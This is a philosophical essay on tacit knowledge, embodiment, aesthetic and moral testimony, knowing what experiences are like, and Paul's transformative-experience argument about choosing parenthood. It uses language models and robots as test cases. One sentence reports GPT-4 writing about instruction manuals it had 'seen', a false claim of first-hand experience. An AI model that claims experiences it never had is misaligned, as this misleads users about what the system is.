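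Some know-how does seem teachable in a sentence. If a neighbour says to lift the handle while you turn the key, you know how to open her door. But you could already lift handles and turn keys, and she only told you to combine them.

So the question is what the reader of a manual can already do. Suppose a woman who has never ridden a bicycle reads a perfect manual. It tells her how to set the saddle and work the brakes, and what to do at a junction. It tells her to steer towards the side on which she is falling. It can even give her the physics. A rider moving at speed *v* and leaning at an angle θ from the vertical stays balanced on a curve of radius roughly

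*r* = *v*² / (*g* tan θ),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 metres per second and a lean of 10 degrees, the radius is about 14 metres. At half that speed it is under 4 metres, which is why slow riding takes such large movements of the handlebars. The manual would add that to turn left she must first steer slightly to the right, so that the bicycle leans left. Most cyclists do this without realising it, so here the reader knows something about riding that they don't.

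She will still fall off. The manual gives instructions for a lean of two degrees, but she has never felt what two degrees is like, and by the time she has worked out the angle, she is leaning at ten. She can't tell how hard to push the handlebars to make the turn she wants, and she has to do all this several times a second while watching the traffic. She lacks what Collins calls somatic tacit knowledge, which, as the blog Commoncog explains, people acquire only by physical practice.

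Some of what manuals leave out, however, can be written down once it is understood. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, describe early attempts to build a type of carbon dioxide laser. Scientists working from the circuit diagram naturally stood a heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser did not work. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down in a frame above the electrode. This kept one of the wires short, which was essential, though at first many of them did not know why the arrangement worked. Once physicists understood the reason, they wrote it down, and a diagram with a note would then have been enough. A model trained on the later literature would have learned that the wire must be short.

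A machine can also make more use of the bicycle manual than the woman can. If it has a tilt sensor that reports the lean in degrees and a motor that turns the handlebars by a set amount, it can follow the formula from the start. Engineers have built bicycles that balance themselves in roughly this way. The woman fails because she can't turn the words "two degrees" into a feeling she can recognise or a push she can make. Lewis allowed that some machine might be able to make a template from a description, and such machines exist for balance. But their engineers had to connect the formula to the sensor and the motor, and a text-trained model has neither.

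### Madeleine and the talking lion

Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher who criticised artificial intelligence for decades, would have said that Collins concedes too much even before the bicycle example. Dreyfus held that computers could not be intelligent without bodies. People understand what a chair is, for instance, because their knees bend and they sit down to write and listen to lectures. On his view, someone who could not take part in a practice could not fully understand talk about it.

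The computer scientist Douglas Lenat answered with the case of Madeleine, a woman whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described. She was almost totally disabled from birth, but Sacks reported that she spoke fluently. Dreyfus and the philosopher Evan Selinger replied that Madeleine still had a body with a front and a back, and a sense of which was which. They argued that her language depended on this and that a computer had nothing like it.

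In reply, Collins agreed that a language depends on the bodies of the people who developed it, but argued that an individual with a different body can still learn it. Ludwig Wittgenstein said that if a lion could talk, we would not understand it. Collins thinks this is because most of the lion's friends would be lions. A lion cub capable of conversation and raised among people could learn to talk about chairs as they do, despite having different legs. Similarly, people would not talk about tennis as they do if nobody played it, but any one person can learn to talk that way without playing.

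This answers the argument about chairs but doesn't fully answer the one about Madeleine, who could hear and feel and had people looking after her. Her case suggests that a person needs very little movement to become fluent, but leaves open whether she could have become fluent with no body at all. Collins and Evans also admit Sacks is not a reliable source on this question, because he was writing for another purpose. Collins now thinks his hypothesis may fail for some people with severe limitations from birth, since the relevant parts of the brain may need early experience to develop.

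Language models have since shown that fluent writing does not require a body, which counts against Dreyfus. They were also awkward for Collins, who had agreed with Lenat about bodies but still held that computers could not be intelligent, because they could not be socialised. As late as 2016, he called fluent speech by computers "a distant dream".

### Written text and spoken talk

Collins has changed his mind about fluency but not about socialisation. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) accepts that models have become startlingly better at handling language, but complains that they have no moral compass, since ChatGPT gives fabrications as fluently as facts. Collins and Thorne think the models succeed because they come closer than earlier AI to being embedded in human society, but still lack *spoken* talk, especially the talk within small groups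 of experts.

Collins and Thorne's main example is a paper by a physics professor who argued that the standard design for gravitational-wave detectors could not work. Collins sent it to several physicists in the field. One said that the text was good, the figures were clear, and the author obviously knew how to write a scientific paper. They all ignored it anyway. They had never heard of the journal, the author had little record of achievement, and the paper belonged to a type of attack on relativity that they considered long out of date. Little of this could be learned from the paper itself. Collins and Thorne allow that a model might find similar criteria by chance from patterns in the published literature, but they argue that such patterns would also rule out every radical new idea.

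They also claim that models seem to get cleverer mainly because people write down more settled answers for them to absorb, or correct the models by hand. That may be true of some well-known puzzles, but it can't be the whole explanation, because models have now proved mathematical results that had no written solution.

The point about speech is more persuasive, but it matters less for bodily experience than for frontier physics. Only a few hundred people may know why a certain physics paper is not worth reading, and they may never write it down, but millions know what a blister is like, and many of them discuss it online much as they would in person. Collins and Thorne count emails and text messages between people who know each other as a continuation of conversation. If Collins is right that a person can learn from talk what playing tennis involves, that supports much of the second-hand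 embodiment argument. Its defender would still have to explain how the person in the wheelchair came to know what a calf cramp feels like, and Collins's tests could not detect whether that person knew.

Collins and Thorne also consider a model that could sit in on the physicists' conversations. They think it would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics, which Collins also lacks, but they do not say that it would need hands.

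### From words to a robot's arm

Recent robots seem to offer the defender better evidence, because their developers take a model that has learned largely from words and pictures and adapt it to move things. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Google's Gemini Robotics and the π series from the company Physical Intelligence. To train such a model, people typically steer a robot by remote control through a task such as folding a shirt. Each recording pairs the instruction, camera images and joint positions with the movement that came next, and training adjusts the model until it predicts the movements well.

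The further training for a new task can be short. Google reported in 2025 that Gemini Robotics succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time on seven of eight new tasks after at most 100 demonstrations of each. Recording the demonstrations for a task took between 15 minutes and an hour. If so little training is enough, the model may already have had most of the skill.

It had, but not from text. Before it was trained on any of those demonstrations, Gemini Robotics had learned from thousands of hours of earlier ones, which people recorded over a year by steering robot arms. Similarly, a good tennis player who takes up squash improves quickly.

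Physical Intelligence's work on its π0.5 model, also from 2025, shows more clearly what the words and pictures contribute. The developers trained versions of the model with some of the material left out. Without the captions, questions and other material from the web, the robot was much worse at picking out kinds of object missing from its robot training. Without the recordings from other robots, it did worse in general. So the web material helped the robot work out which thing on the table was the funnel, but it learned how to grip a funnel mostly from recordings of robots gripping things. Similarly, the bicycle manual can help a reader identify the parts of a bicycle, but the reader learns to ride mostly by practising.

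These models had all learned from images, so we cannot tell from them what text does by itself. In a simpler experiment in 2022, Machel Reid and colleagues took small language models trained only on text and trained them further on recorded movements of simulated bodies that hop, walk and run. The models learned faster than ones with no earlier training, and controlled the bodies somewhat better. Zecheng Wang and colleagues later replaced the text with randomly generated sequences of symbols and found at least as large an advantage, so the benefit of training on text apparently did not come from knowledge of how bodies move.

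Coelho Mollo and Millière add that attaching a language model to a robot that carries out its commands does not by itself let the model refer to anything new. They see a real difference in the newer systems, where training preserves some internal states because they help the robot act successfully. This also suggests that the robot's know-how comes from being trained to act. A little coaching might have improved the 2023 models' poor ratings of words for hand movements, but no coaching in ratings would have taught them to hold a cup.

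A fairer test of the defender's claim would compare two models trained on equally large amounts of text, one with every passage about handling objects removed. Researchers could give both the same robot arm and demonstrations. If the model trained on text about jars needed fewer demonstrations to open one, some of the skill would have come from the text.

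## A painting known only from a friend's report

We don't expect to learn a skill, such as opening a jar, just by hearing about it, but we learn facts from one another all the time. If a friend says that the bus stop is on Main Street, you can believe her, walk there and tell someone else. If she says that a painting she saw at an exhibition is beautiful, you can also trust her judgement and book a ticket. But if a colleague asks about the painting, something is wrong with simply answering "It's beautiful", and it helps to say that you are going by what a friend told you.

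Philosophers call a verdict like hers, with no reasons attached, pure testimony. Pessimists think we should not form beliefs about beauty from pure testimony, while optimists think we may, provided the speaker is reliable.

### Seeing for yourself

Pessimism goes back at least to Immanuel Kant, who wrote in 1790 that a hundred voices praising a poem would not make a man find it beautiful. In 1980, the British philosopher Richard Wollheim stated what he called the acquaintance principle, which holds that judgements of aesthetic value "must be based on first-hand experience of their objects" and that, except within very narrow limits, one person cannot pass them on to another. Wollheim uses "acquaintance" more loosely than Russell did. Seeing a painting satisfies Wollheim's principle, but Russell would say that you were acquainted only with its colours and shapes.

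Hopkins (2006), in *How to Form Aesthetic Belief*, points out that under the principle you could not conclude that a painting was beautiful until you had seen it, even if every painting with certain proportions were beautiful and you knew that this one had them. He thinks this is too strict in some cases. People judge buildings from photographs, and although a reproduction loses much of Cézanne's intensity, it preserves Edward Hopper's blandness perfectly. People also judge which clothes would go together by imagining them. So he loosens the principle to allow pictures and sensory imagination, as long as the person grasps *in that experience* that the belief is true.

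The concession about imagination allows for some descriptions. If your friend describes the painting in enough detail, you may be able to picture it and judge it for yourself, but only if you have seen colours and shapes before.

### Knowledge that you may not use

In *How to be a Pessimist about Aesthetic Testimony* (2011), Hopkins describes two kinds of pessimist. Some hold that the knowledge is *unavailable*, meaning that your friend's word cannot give you knowledge that the painting is beautiful. Others hold that it is *unusable*, meaning that her word can give you this knowledge but another norm forbids you to form a belief that way.

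Unavailability is hard to defend. If your friend's word gives you no knowledge because there are no truths about beauty, you wouldn't learn any by visiting the exhibition either, yet pessimists want you to go and look. If people disagree too much about art for anyone to count as reliable, you have reason to doubt your own judgement too. Hopkins also points out that you could check her record. Suppose she has recommended forty paintings, and when you saw them you agreed about thirty-eight. You then have good inductive evidence about the forty-first. If believing her still seems wrong, the reason can't be that her word gives you no knowledge.

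Hopkins argues that experts follow norms that forbid them to believe some things they are in a position to know, odd as this may sound. A historian may think that a colleague is a better historian than she is and knows the answer to some central question in their field, yet she may refuse to adopt that answer until she has worked through the evidence herself.

For art, the norm might be Wollheim's principle or what Hopkins calls the Requirement, that you must grasp what makes the belief true, such as the shape and colouring that make a pot beautiful. Hopkins does not choose between them, and he admits that it is unclear why either should have authority over us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024) describes one answer, from C. Thi Nguyen. He thinks that in art we mainly value the activity of forming judgements, so accepting someone else's verdict is like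 taking a taxi to the finish line of a marathon.

The pessimist still has to explain why you may book a ticket on a friend's recommendation. Hopkins says that the norm lapses when you can neither investigate for yourself nor stay neutral, as when a dozen films are showing and you have time for one. Once you have seen the film, however, he thinks your friend's opinion should count for nothing, even if you leave the cinema unsure what to think. An optimist has trouble explaining this, because a reliable friend's opinion ought to tip the balance.

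### What optimists say

Optimists can argue that her opinion still counts. Brian Laetz notes that people ask others when their own feelings about a work are mixed. Optimists also point to cases where relying on testimony seems normal, such as judging a lost work.

*Aesthetic Testimony*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, reviews the first book on the subject, in which Jon Robson defends optimism about such testimony. In one of his test cases, a friend who knows a lot about art says that the Rothko Chapel is a masterpiece. Robson agrees that simply believing her seems wrong. He suggests that in any subject, the standard for knowledge rises when the question matters and you could easily settle it yourself. The reviewer wonders whether this works for someone who doesn't care much about art, since believing the friend may seem just as wrong then.

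Robson has a separate explanation for why "It's beautiful" sounds wrong from someone who has not looked. People who make such remarks signal that they have taste and have taken the trouble to use it. The signal would be worthless if people could send it by repeating someone else's opinion, so there is a norm against saying that a painting is beautiful without having seen it, though not against believing that it is. The reviewer objects that even with this norm the remark is weak evidence of taste, since the speaker may be "just mouthing off". Another explanation is that the remark merely suggests that the speaker has seen the painting. But speakers can usually cancel a suggestion, as in "Jill has four cars, and perhaps more", whereas adding "but I haven't seen it" makes "It's beautiful" sound worse.

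The optimists have the better case about belief. Your friend's record is good evidence, and refusing to use it looks more like a policy for getting the most out of art than a response to ignorance. But Aaron Meskin, a leading optimist, grants that testimony may never provide aesthetic experience or appreciation, so you may know that the painting is beautiful without knowing how it looks.

Similarly, on Robson's account, a chatbot that calls a painting beautiful could know that it is beautiful and still break the norm that requires first-hand experience to say so. GPT-4 went further when it wrote about instruction manuals "I've seen", because it explicitly claimed to have had that experience.

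### Being told that eating meat is wrong

Moral testimony raises a similar puzzle. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) imagines you wondering whether it is permissible to eat meat. You can take a friend's word on whether animals suffer. But if she tells you that eating them is wrong, it seems odd just to accept that and act on it. Wollheim's principle does not explain this, since he exempted moral judgements from it.

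Hills allows that you could come to *know* that eating meat is wrong in this way. On her view, you would still not understand why it is wrong. To understand why *p*, you must judge that *p* and that *q* is the reason. Suppose for the sake of illustration that eating meat is wrong (*p*) because farming makes animals suffer (*q*). In suitable circumstances, you must also be able to:

1. follow someone else's explanation of why eating meat is wrong;
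2. explain it in your own words;
3. conclude from the suffering that eating meat is wrong, or probably wrong;
4. draw the right conclusion in a similar case, for instance about eggs, from the relevant facts about hens;
5. give the suffering as the explanation when told that eating meat is wrong;
6. give the right explanation in the similar case when told the conclusion.

Like know-how, these abilities usually take practice, so people do not gain them just by being told a verdict. Hills thinks they matter because they help people judge new cases correctly, and because acting well involves acting for the right reasons. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him it was right does the right thing, but on her view his action has no moral worth.

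*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) argues that there is nothing wrong with relying on moral testimony, which people do whenever they take moral advice. In one example, a couple planning a wedding wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents for more money. They know that self-interest may bias them, so they ask a friend and accept her answer. Thinking further might only help them talk themselves out of her answer. Some people are also better at spotting unfairness, much as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays.

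Sliwa thinks the disturbing examples have other explanations. In one, a man sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his new suit to save her. His fault is that he needs to ask, but since he does, he should take the advice. Someone who gives up meat on a friend's word has a different problem. Thoughtful people disagree about eating meat, so she can't assume her friend is right, just as the owner of a disputed Monet can't settle whether it is genuine by picking one expert. Hills replies that this explains part of the oddity but may not explain all of it.

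Sliwa's other point, that testimony can include reasons, is more relevant to language models. Someone can tell you, for instance, that a remark was wrong because it was cruel. A model's training text contains a vast number of such explanations as well as bare verdicts, and every ability on Hills's list can be exercised in words. If moral understanding consists of those abilities, lacking a body isn't an obvious obstacle to it. But in a later paper, *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa objects that Hills's account overlooks the importance of first-hand experience. Someone who has been humiliated, for example, may see at once why a prank is cruel, while others have to work it out.

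### Learning what war is like

What people say about their own experiences is also testimony, and most philosophers have doubted that it can teach others what those experiences are like. David Lewis wrote that anyone who has not smelled a skunk does not know what it is like. But people keep trying to tell one another what their experiences are like. Karl Marlantes, who fought in Vietnam, wrote *What It Is Like to Go to War* partly for politicians deciding whether to send others. The journalist Stan Grant tried to tell non-Indigenous Australians what racism is like for people like him. The philosopher Nancy Sherman has never been to war, but she has interviewed hundreds of veterans, and it would be strange to say that she has learned nothing about what war is like.

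Cath (2018), in *Knowing What It Is Like and Testimony*, tries to accommodate both sides. He starts from the idea that you know what an experience is like if, for some way *w*, you know that *w* is a way it feels. Testimony can provide knowledge of this form, but it may not be the right kind. Suppose that Mary, still in her black-and-white room, has a device that shows her the brain state of someone who is seeing red. She can point at it and correctly think, "That is the way it feels to see red." Like Hannah watching the cyclist, she knows a relevant fact but not in the way that matters.

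Cath distinguishes three grades of such knowledge. You have *gold-standard* knowledge of how war feels if your concept of the feeling comes from attending to your own experience of war. Your knowledge is *silver-standard* if the concept comes from attending to relevantly similar experiences of your own, and *bronze-standard* if you know that war feels a certain way but don't grasp the feeling through any experience of your own.

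The idea behind the silver standard comes from Kendall Walton. In his example, Emily knows that Oscar is exploring a cave, imagines herself in his place and starts to panic. She might conclude only that he is panicking too, or she might use her own panic as a sample and think, "Oscar feels like *this*." The sample takes the place of a descriptive word. In Cath's main example, Mary has never been to war but has worked for years as an ambulance officer. She reads Marlantes and learns that parts of war resemble her own encounters with injured and sometimes violent people. She can then use those experiences to form an idea of how war feels.

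Silver-standard knowledge can be better or worse, depending on how similar the experiences are. People can also differ in how much they know. If two researchers have both studied soldiers' guilt and shame, but only one has also studied their comradeship and elation, she knows more about how war feels, although she has been no closer to war than the other. Cath also uses these grades to question an argument about deciding whether to become a parent.

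Someone who has played a lot of paintball might use it as her sample for combat and mistakenly feel that she understands what combat is like. She couldn't learn from her memories of paintball alone that they were unsuitable, so she needs someone like Marlantes to say what is missing. A detailed report can therefore improve her knowledge a great deal, even if it gives her no new sensation. Cath's later book, *Knowing What It Is Like*, points out that no amount of reliable testimony about a trip to the pyramids will give the listener the experience of going there.

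Cath leaves open whether someone with only bronze-standard knowledge knows what war is like. One option is that she never does. Another is that it depends on the conversation, since a reviewer might reasonably praise an expert's "in-depth knowledge of what it is like" to go to war. A third is that saying she knows is true but usually misleading. The last two options would let a defender of the second-hand embodiment argument say truly that a model knows what a burn is like, assuming that it can know things at all. But this would establish very little, because bronze-standard knowledge requires only knowing facts about how burns feel.

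### A new fruit

Suppose a traveller has eaten a fruit that nobody at home has tried. She says it tastes like a ripe pear with lemon squeezed over it, has flesh as creamy as avocado, and leaves a slight burn, like black pepper.

Ana has eaten all of these things. She remembers each one and tries to combine them. Her idea of the fruit will be rough, because flavours can change when they are mixed, but it may be good enough for her to pick the fruit out of three unfamiliar ones while blindfolded. She also has some idea whether she would like it.

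Ben has never tasted or smelled anything. He understands the description well enough to infer that the fruit is both sweet and sour and that some people will screw up their faces when they bite it, and he could write a decent label for it. But he has no memory of pear or lemon, and if the traveller explains that pears taste a bit like apples, she has only named another taste he doesn't know. He has felt smooth food in his mouth, though, and people feel the burn of pepper rather than taste it. So he gets silver-standard knowledge of the texture and the burn, but only bronze-standard knowledge of the flavour.

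A text-trained model that receives the same description has never felt smooth food or pepper either. Unless it has some relevant experience that nobody knows about, it can get at most bronze-standard knowledge of the whole fruit.

Ana and Ben heard the same words, so the difference between them must come from what they already had. This counts against premise 2, which says that people's words carry the content of their experience. A defender might reply that a record contains music even if nobody owns a record player. On this view, the taste is in the traveller's words, but Ben has no way to recover it from them.

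Unlike a record, which produces much the same music on any working player, a description can lead different listeners to imagine different things. Suppose that to a third listener, Cleo, pears have always tasted the way onions taste to everyone else. She would follow the traveller's description as easily as Ana but imagine a very different taste. The word "pear" would still refer to the same fruit, and she couldn't tell from the sentence that anything had gone wrong. Listeners can learn from the words which of their own experiences to use and how to combine them, but they have to supply the experiences.

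Premise 2 is still plausible if "content" means facts, since Ben learned many of them. If it means how things feel, a description can help a listener reach something close to the right feeling, but only by drawing on feelings she has had. This may also explain why the stronger reading is tempting. A person who reads "the water was so cold that my hands stopped working" may remember the feeling of her own cold hands so quickly that she thinks it came from the page.

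## Choosing to become a parent

Ana has only a rough idea of how the traveller's fruit tastes, but this hardly matters, because she can try a slice and spit it out. Nobody can try out having a child in this way. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the American philosopher L. A. Paul argued that a childless woman cannot know what having a child would be like for her. If so, she cannot rationally choose by comparing that life with the one she has.

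Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if it teaches someone what it is like and she could not have learned this without having it. One of her examples is tasting a durian. Paul thinks that eating other fruit can't teach you what it tastes like, however much you eat. Eating another strawberry doesn't count, even if it is sweeter than you expected, because you already know what that kind of experience is like.

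An experience is *personally transformative* if it changes what a person cares about most, which tasting a durian rarely does. A *transformative experience* in the full sense also teaches you what it is like, which you couldn't have known beforehand. Becoming a vampire would do both, since you would learn what being a vampire is like and start wanting to drink blood. Paul thinks that having a first child usually does both too.

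### The missing values

In decision theory, the standard account of rational choice, the expected value of an action A is

EV(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ | A) × V(A, Sᵢ).

Here P(Sᵢ | A) is the probability that situation Sᵢ comes about if the person does A, and V(A, Sᵢ) is how much she values that outcome. She should choose the action with the highest total.

In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) describes a diner who has to choose between a plain steak and an unusual seafood dish. Suppose the diner values the steak at 6 out of 10. She thinks the seafood has a 40 per cent chance of being delicious, which she would value at 9, and a 60 per cent chance of being chewy and fishy, which she would value at 2. Its expected value is 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.8, so she should order the steak. She can calculate this because she has eaten good and bad seafood before.

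Now suppose she is deciding whether to have a child, and that an easy baby and a difficult one are equally likely. The expected value of having the child is

0.5 × V(child, easy) + 0.5 × V(child, difficult).

A doctor might help her estimate the two probabilities more accurately. But Paul says that if the values depend on what each life would be like for her, she can't fill in either value, even roughly. Someone who decides against children has the same problem, because she is comparing her present life with one she can't evaluate.

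She can't leave the unknown values out and decide on the basis of money, sleep and career, because what it is like to have the child might be so good or so bad that it outweighs everything else. She also can't use the rules that decision theorists have devised for people who don't know the probabilities. Under one such rule, she would compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the least bad. She wouldn't need probabilities for that, but she would still need the values of the outcomes.

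Paul's argument applies only to people who choose by asking what parenthood would be like for them. Someone who wants an heir, or who thinks she has a duty to have children or a duty not to, may have other grounds for choosing. Paul takes no view on whether people should have children.

### Asking people who have children

Paul argues that asking parents won't supply the missing values, because no description will teach a childless person what having a child is like, just as David Lewis said that no lesson could teach him the taste of Vegemite. She concedes that if a perfect physical duplicate of you had a child and then told you what values to assign, you could use them in the formula. But she thinks you still probably wouldn't know what having a child was like.

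The example of the duplicate, which Paul dismisses as science fiction, shows that a person can learn how much she would value an experience without learning what it is like. Other parents are imperfect duplicates, so how much she can learn from them depends on how closely they resemble her.

In *Transformative experience and decision theory*, Pettigrew builds this idea into the formula. Decision theory already handles uncertainty about the world, such as whether the baby will be difficult. He suggests treating your future values as another uncertainty. Each possible situation then specifies both how things turn out and how much you would value them. You can list these possibilities without imagining any of the lives involved, because each value is only a number.

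In Pettigrew's example, a survey of people like you finds that 70 per cent assign a high value to being a parent and 30 per cent a low one. Suppose that "high" means 8 out of 10 and "low" means 3, and that you would value staying childless at 6. With no other evidence, the expected value of having a child is

0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 = 6.5,

which is slightly more than 6. The result is delicate. If only 55 per cent of the parents had said 8, the total would be 5.75 and you should stay childless. The two options are level at 60 per cent.

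Paul's objection about Vegemite seems to apply here. To someone who says that it must taste either delicious or disgusting, she replies that he would still need to know *how* delicious or disgusting, which takes experience. A number conveys degree better than an adjective, though, provided the scale means something to the person using it. If a friend says that the first year with her baby was about as good as the year you shared a flat, you can place her year on your own scale without knowing how it felt.

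Finding good numbers is harder. People who expected to hate parenthood are less likely to have become parents, so a survey of parents may be a poor guide for someone who is undecided. Satisfaction ratings are also not quite the values the formula requires, since a person may reasonably prefer a safe 6 to a gamble between 8 and 3. The surveys Paul cites are less encouraging than the example. By many measures, parents with children at home were on average less satisfied with their lives than other people. People who had never had children were about as satisfied as those whose children had grown up and left.

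In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Harman (2015) defends relying on what others say with a simpler case. Many people have opened a mysterious box. They all report an amazing experience unlike anything they had expected, they are all glad they opened it, and they seem to be living more fulfilling lives. It would be rational for you to open the box, even though you have no idea what is in it. If everyone had instead come away miserable, it would be rational to leave it shut.

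People agree less about parenthood than about the box. Harman points out that parents who love their child are glad the child exists, and reasonably so, even if their lives would have gone better without children. "Are you glad you had her?" is therefore a bad question to ask them. Harman thinks that discussing the reasons for a parent's verdict can show whether it depends on this gladness. A woman deciding whether to have children would learn more by asking parents what has become better and worse, and by asking older people without children the same thing.

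### Five minutes with a stranger

People are often bad at predicting their feelings. *Time* reports, for example, that people overestimate how unhappy they would be after becoming disabled and how happy they would be after winning a prize. In *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (2009), Daniel Gilbert and three colleagues tested whether other people's reactions are a better guide than one's own imagination.

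In their first experiment, 25 undergraduate women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date with a particular man. Some saw his photograph and read his personal profile. The others learned only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. After the date, each woman reported how much she had enjoyed it. Those who had seen only the other woman's report predicted more accurately. A second experiment, in which 88 students predicted how they would feel about another student's evaluation of them, gave the same result.

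According to Discover, 84 per cent of the women wrongly thought the photograph and profile would help them more. Independent judges made the same mistake.

A reader can't learn from a rating alone what the date was like, or even whether the man was funny. The experiment is therefore a good example of people learning how much they will value something without learning what it will be like. It also bears on the second-hand embodiment argument, because ratings and verdicts are easy to put into words, and a text-trained model has processed far more of them than any prospective parent could read. The model might predict fairly well how a particular woman would rate her life as a mother, even if it knew as little about how that life would feel as the women in the experiment knew about how their dates would feel.

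But a speed date is very different from having a child. The Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009) advises readers to ask a total stranger, whereas the paper describes the other person as a neighbour in the participant's social network. Students at one university probably have more similar tastes than strangers do. Talking to a man for five minutes was also a familiar kind of experience for them. Most importantly, the other woman had met the same man, whereas a friend can only tell you how much she enjoyed raising her own child.

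Gilbert accepts that other people's reactions are a poor guide when they vary widely, though he thinks this is rare. He told Harvard Magazine that if two randomly chosen people ranked all human experiences from best to worst, their lists would overlap by 99 per cent. That may be right about experiences like toothache and holidays, but it is less helpful to someone choosing between two lives that many sensible people have chosen and enjoyed.

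Other methods can also improve predictions. Walsh and Ayton (2009) describe exercises that made people's predictions about life in poor health less gloomy by drawing their attention to how patients adapt. People may imagine the illness quite well but forget that they would get used to it.

### Sally follows the evidence

Paul thinks that choosing by statistics, even excellent ones, would give up something people want from such a choice. She imagines Sally, who has always believed that a child would make her happy but decides against having one because, according to the statistics, she will be better off without. She also imagines Anne, who has always expected to be miserable as a mother but, in a world where the statistics favoured having children, would have a child because of them. Paul finds both decisions bizarre. In a passage that Pettigrew quotes, she says that people want to choose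 "in a way that is true to ourselves", by consulting their own preferences and then living with the results.

Pettigrew replies that Sally need not be deferring to anyone. Unlike someone who ignores her own values to obey a moral code she doesn't accept, Sally can use the survey to predict her own values. She would stop relying on it if she discovered that the people surveyed disagreed with her about everything else.

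This answers the objection that statistics reflect other people's values. It also suggests what is wrong with Sally's reasoning as Paul describes it. Sally shouldn't ignore her lifelong wish for a child, because it is evidence about how much she would value having one. Paul doubts that people can tell from their own psychology whether they will be among the happy parents, and in 2015 there was little research that could help them. But a wish can be useful evidence even if it is weak. In *Transformative Experience*, Villiger (2024) describes his own proposal along these lines, which combines testimony with reflection on one's past and present desires.

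In *Reply to Symposiasts* (2019), Paul agrees that expert advice can supply the missing values, but not an understanding of the life those values belong to. She could tell a man who was born blind that green would be his favourite colour if he gained his sight, but he still wouldn't know what seeing green was like. Paul thinks such knowledge matters because these choices involve sacrifices. A woman who may lose earnings and promotions by having a child would like to understand why it is worth it, which she can't learn just from being told that its value is high.

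That is a real loss, but it doesn't obviously make the choice irrational. People often make serious sacrifices for something they can't yet picture, as when they emigrate to a country they have never visited. The woman with the number has a reason to have the child, but she lacks the kind of understanding that might help her feel at ease with her decision.

### Which self should decide?

Personal transformation raises a different difficulty. Paul asks readers to suppose that everyone who has had a frontal lobotomy seems happy and content afterwards. Their happiness is no reason to have one. Vampires may be equally delighted to be vampires, but their testimony is evidence of what you would think after becoming one, and you have to decide while you are still human.

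Pettigrew deals with changing values by giving a weight to each of a person's selves. Suppose that a woman now values life as a parent at 4 and her childless life at 6. If she has a child, she will come to value life as a parent at 8, and if she doesn't, her values will stay as they are. Let *w* be the weight she gives to her future self and 1 − *w* the weight she gives to her present self. The value of having the child is then

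4(1 − *w*) + 8*w* = 4 + 4*w*,

which is more than 6 only if *w* is more than one half. So the whole decision depends on *w*, and Pettigrew admits that the formula doesn't say what it should be. A left-wing voter who expects to become right-wing would not want to vote now as her future self would like. On the other hand, someone who always favours her present values may never have a child whom she would have been delighted to have.

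Knowing more about what parenthood is like would not settle this. A woman could know exactly how it would feel to be a devoted mother with no time for her friends and still wonder whether to become one. So although this may be the deepest problem about transformative choices, we learn little from it about the limits of testimony.

Paul proposes that you ask whether you want to discover what the new life is like, instead of which life would be better. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Transformative Experience* explains that someone wondering whether to become a vampire should ask whether she wants to find out what being one is like. Villiger reports that few philosophers have accepted this proposal. If the unknown quality of an experience can outweigh money and sleep, Paul has to explain why it can't also outweigh the value of discovery. The proposal also doesn't help someone choosing between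 two transformative experiences, since she would discover something either way.

### Love for a dog, a sister and a friend's baby

Amy Kind rejects the first step of Paul's argument. She thinks that a childless person may be able to work out what having a child is like by *imaginative scaffolding*, which means taking past experiences and adding to them, removing parts or changing them. People do this when they picture a new sofa in their living room. Parental love may be a new kind of love, but most adults have already loved a parent, a friend, a partner or a dog, and can start from there. Lewis thought that people gain the ability to imagine an experience by having it, but Kind thinks that they can sometimes imagine it first and learn what it is like that way.

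Harman describes something like this in her own life. She sometimes felt parental towards her sister, who is seven years younger, and she had loved a close friend's baby before she became a mother. When her own child arrived, loving the child felt much as she had imagined.

When people say they couldn't imagine what being a parent would be like, Kind replies that they hardly tried. She argues that imagining is a skill, so failing after a few minutes doesn't prove it can't be done. Her son practised a trick table-tennis serve hundreds of times or more before he could do it about one time in three. She gives Temple Grandin as an example of a skilled imaginer. Grandin designs equipment for handling cattle and tests it in her mind with different breeds and in different weather before anyone builds it.

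Skill surely matters, but the comparison with Grandin is less helpful than it looks. She had to imagine shapes, movements and the behaviour of cattle correctly, and she could learn from her mistakes once the equipment was in use. A woman imagining parental love gets no such feedback until she has a child. Kind reports that the few people in her audiences who had seriously tried to imagine this love beforehand all said they had been roughly right, but they were relying on their memory of what they had imagined.

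Paul remains sceptical. She asks us to imagine telling a veteran that you know what it was like to fight in Vietnam because you have seen a graphic film about it. But Kind's view doesn't imply that seeing a film is enough. Cath's ambulance officer, who reads about war and draws on her own experience of emergencies, has much more to go on than someone who has only seen a film.

Villiger cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, who found that people predicted their feelings about transformative outcomes no less accurately than their feelings about familiar ones. This is a difficulty for Paul, whose argument requires new kinds of experience to pose a special problem. The finding supports Kind only modestly, because people also predict their feelings about familiar events rather badly. And a person may predict that she will be happy without having any idea what the happiness will be like.

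According to the John Templeton Foundation, Paul and a colleague are surveying expectant parents before and after the birth to see whether they feel they have learned something profound that only the experience could teach. It would be most useful to compare what parents write beforehand with what they write afterwards, because a new parent can be astonished by a feeling she had described quite accurately six months earlier.

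Randell points out in *Familiar transformative experiences* that if people can imagine these experiences in advance, as views like Kind's imply, it is unclear how the experiences could be epistemically transformative. Kind accepts that most of them are not. She allows that Mary's first sight of red may be an exception, though she mentions Paul Churchland's suggestion that colours might be like musical chords. A trained musician can imagine an unfamiliar chord from its notes, and perhaps colours also have parts that nobody has noticed yet.

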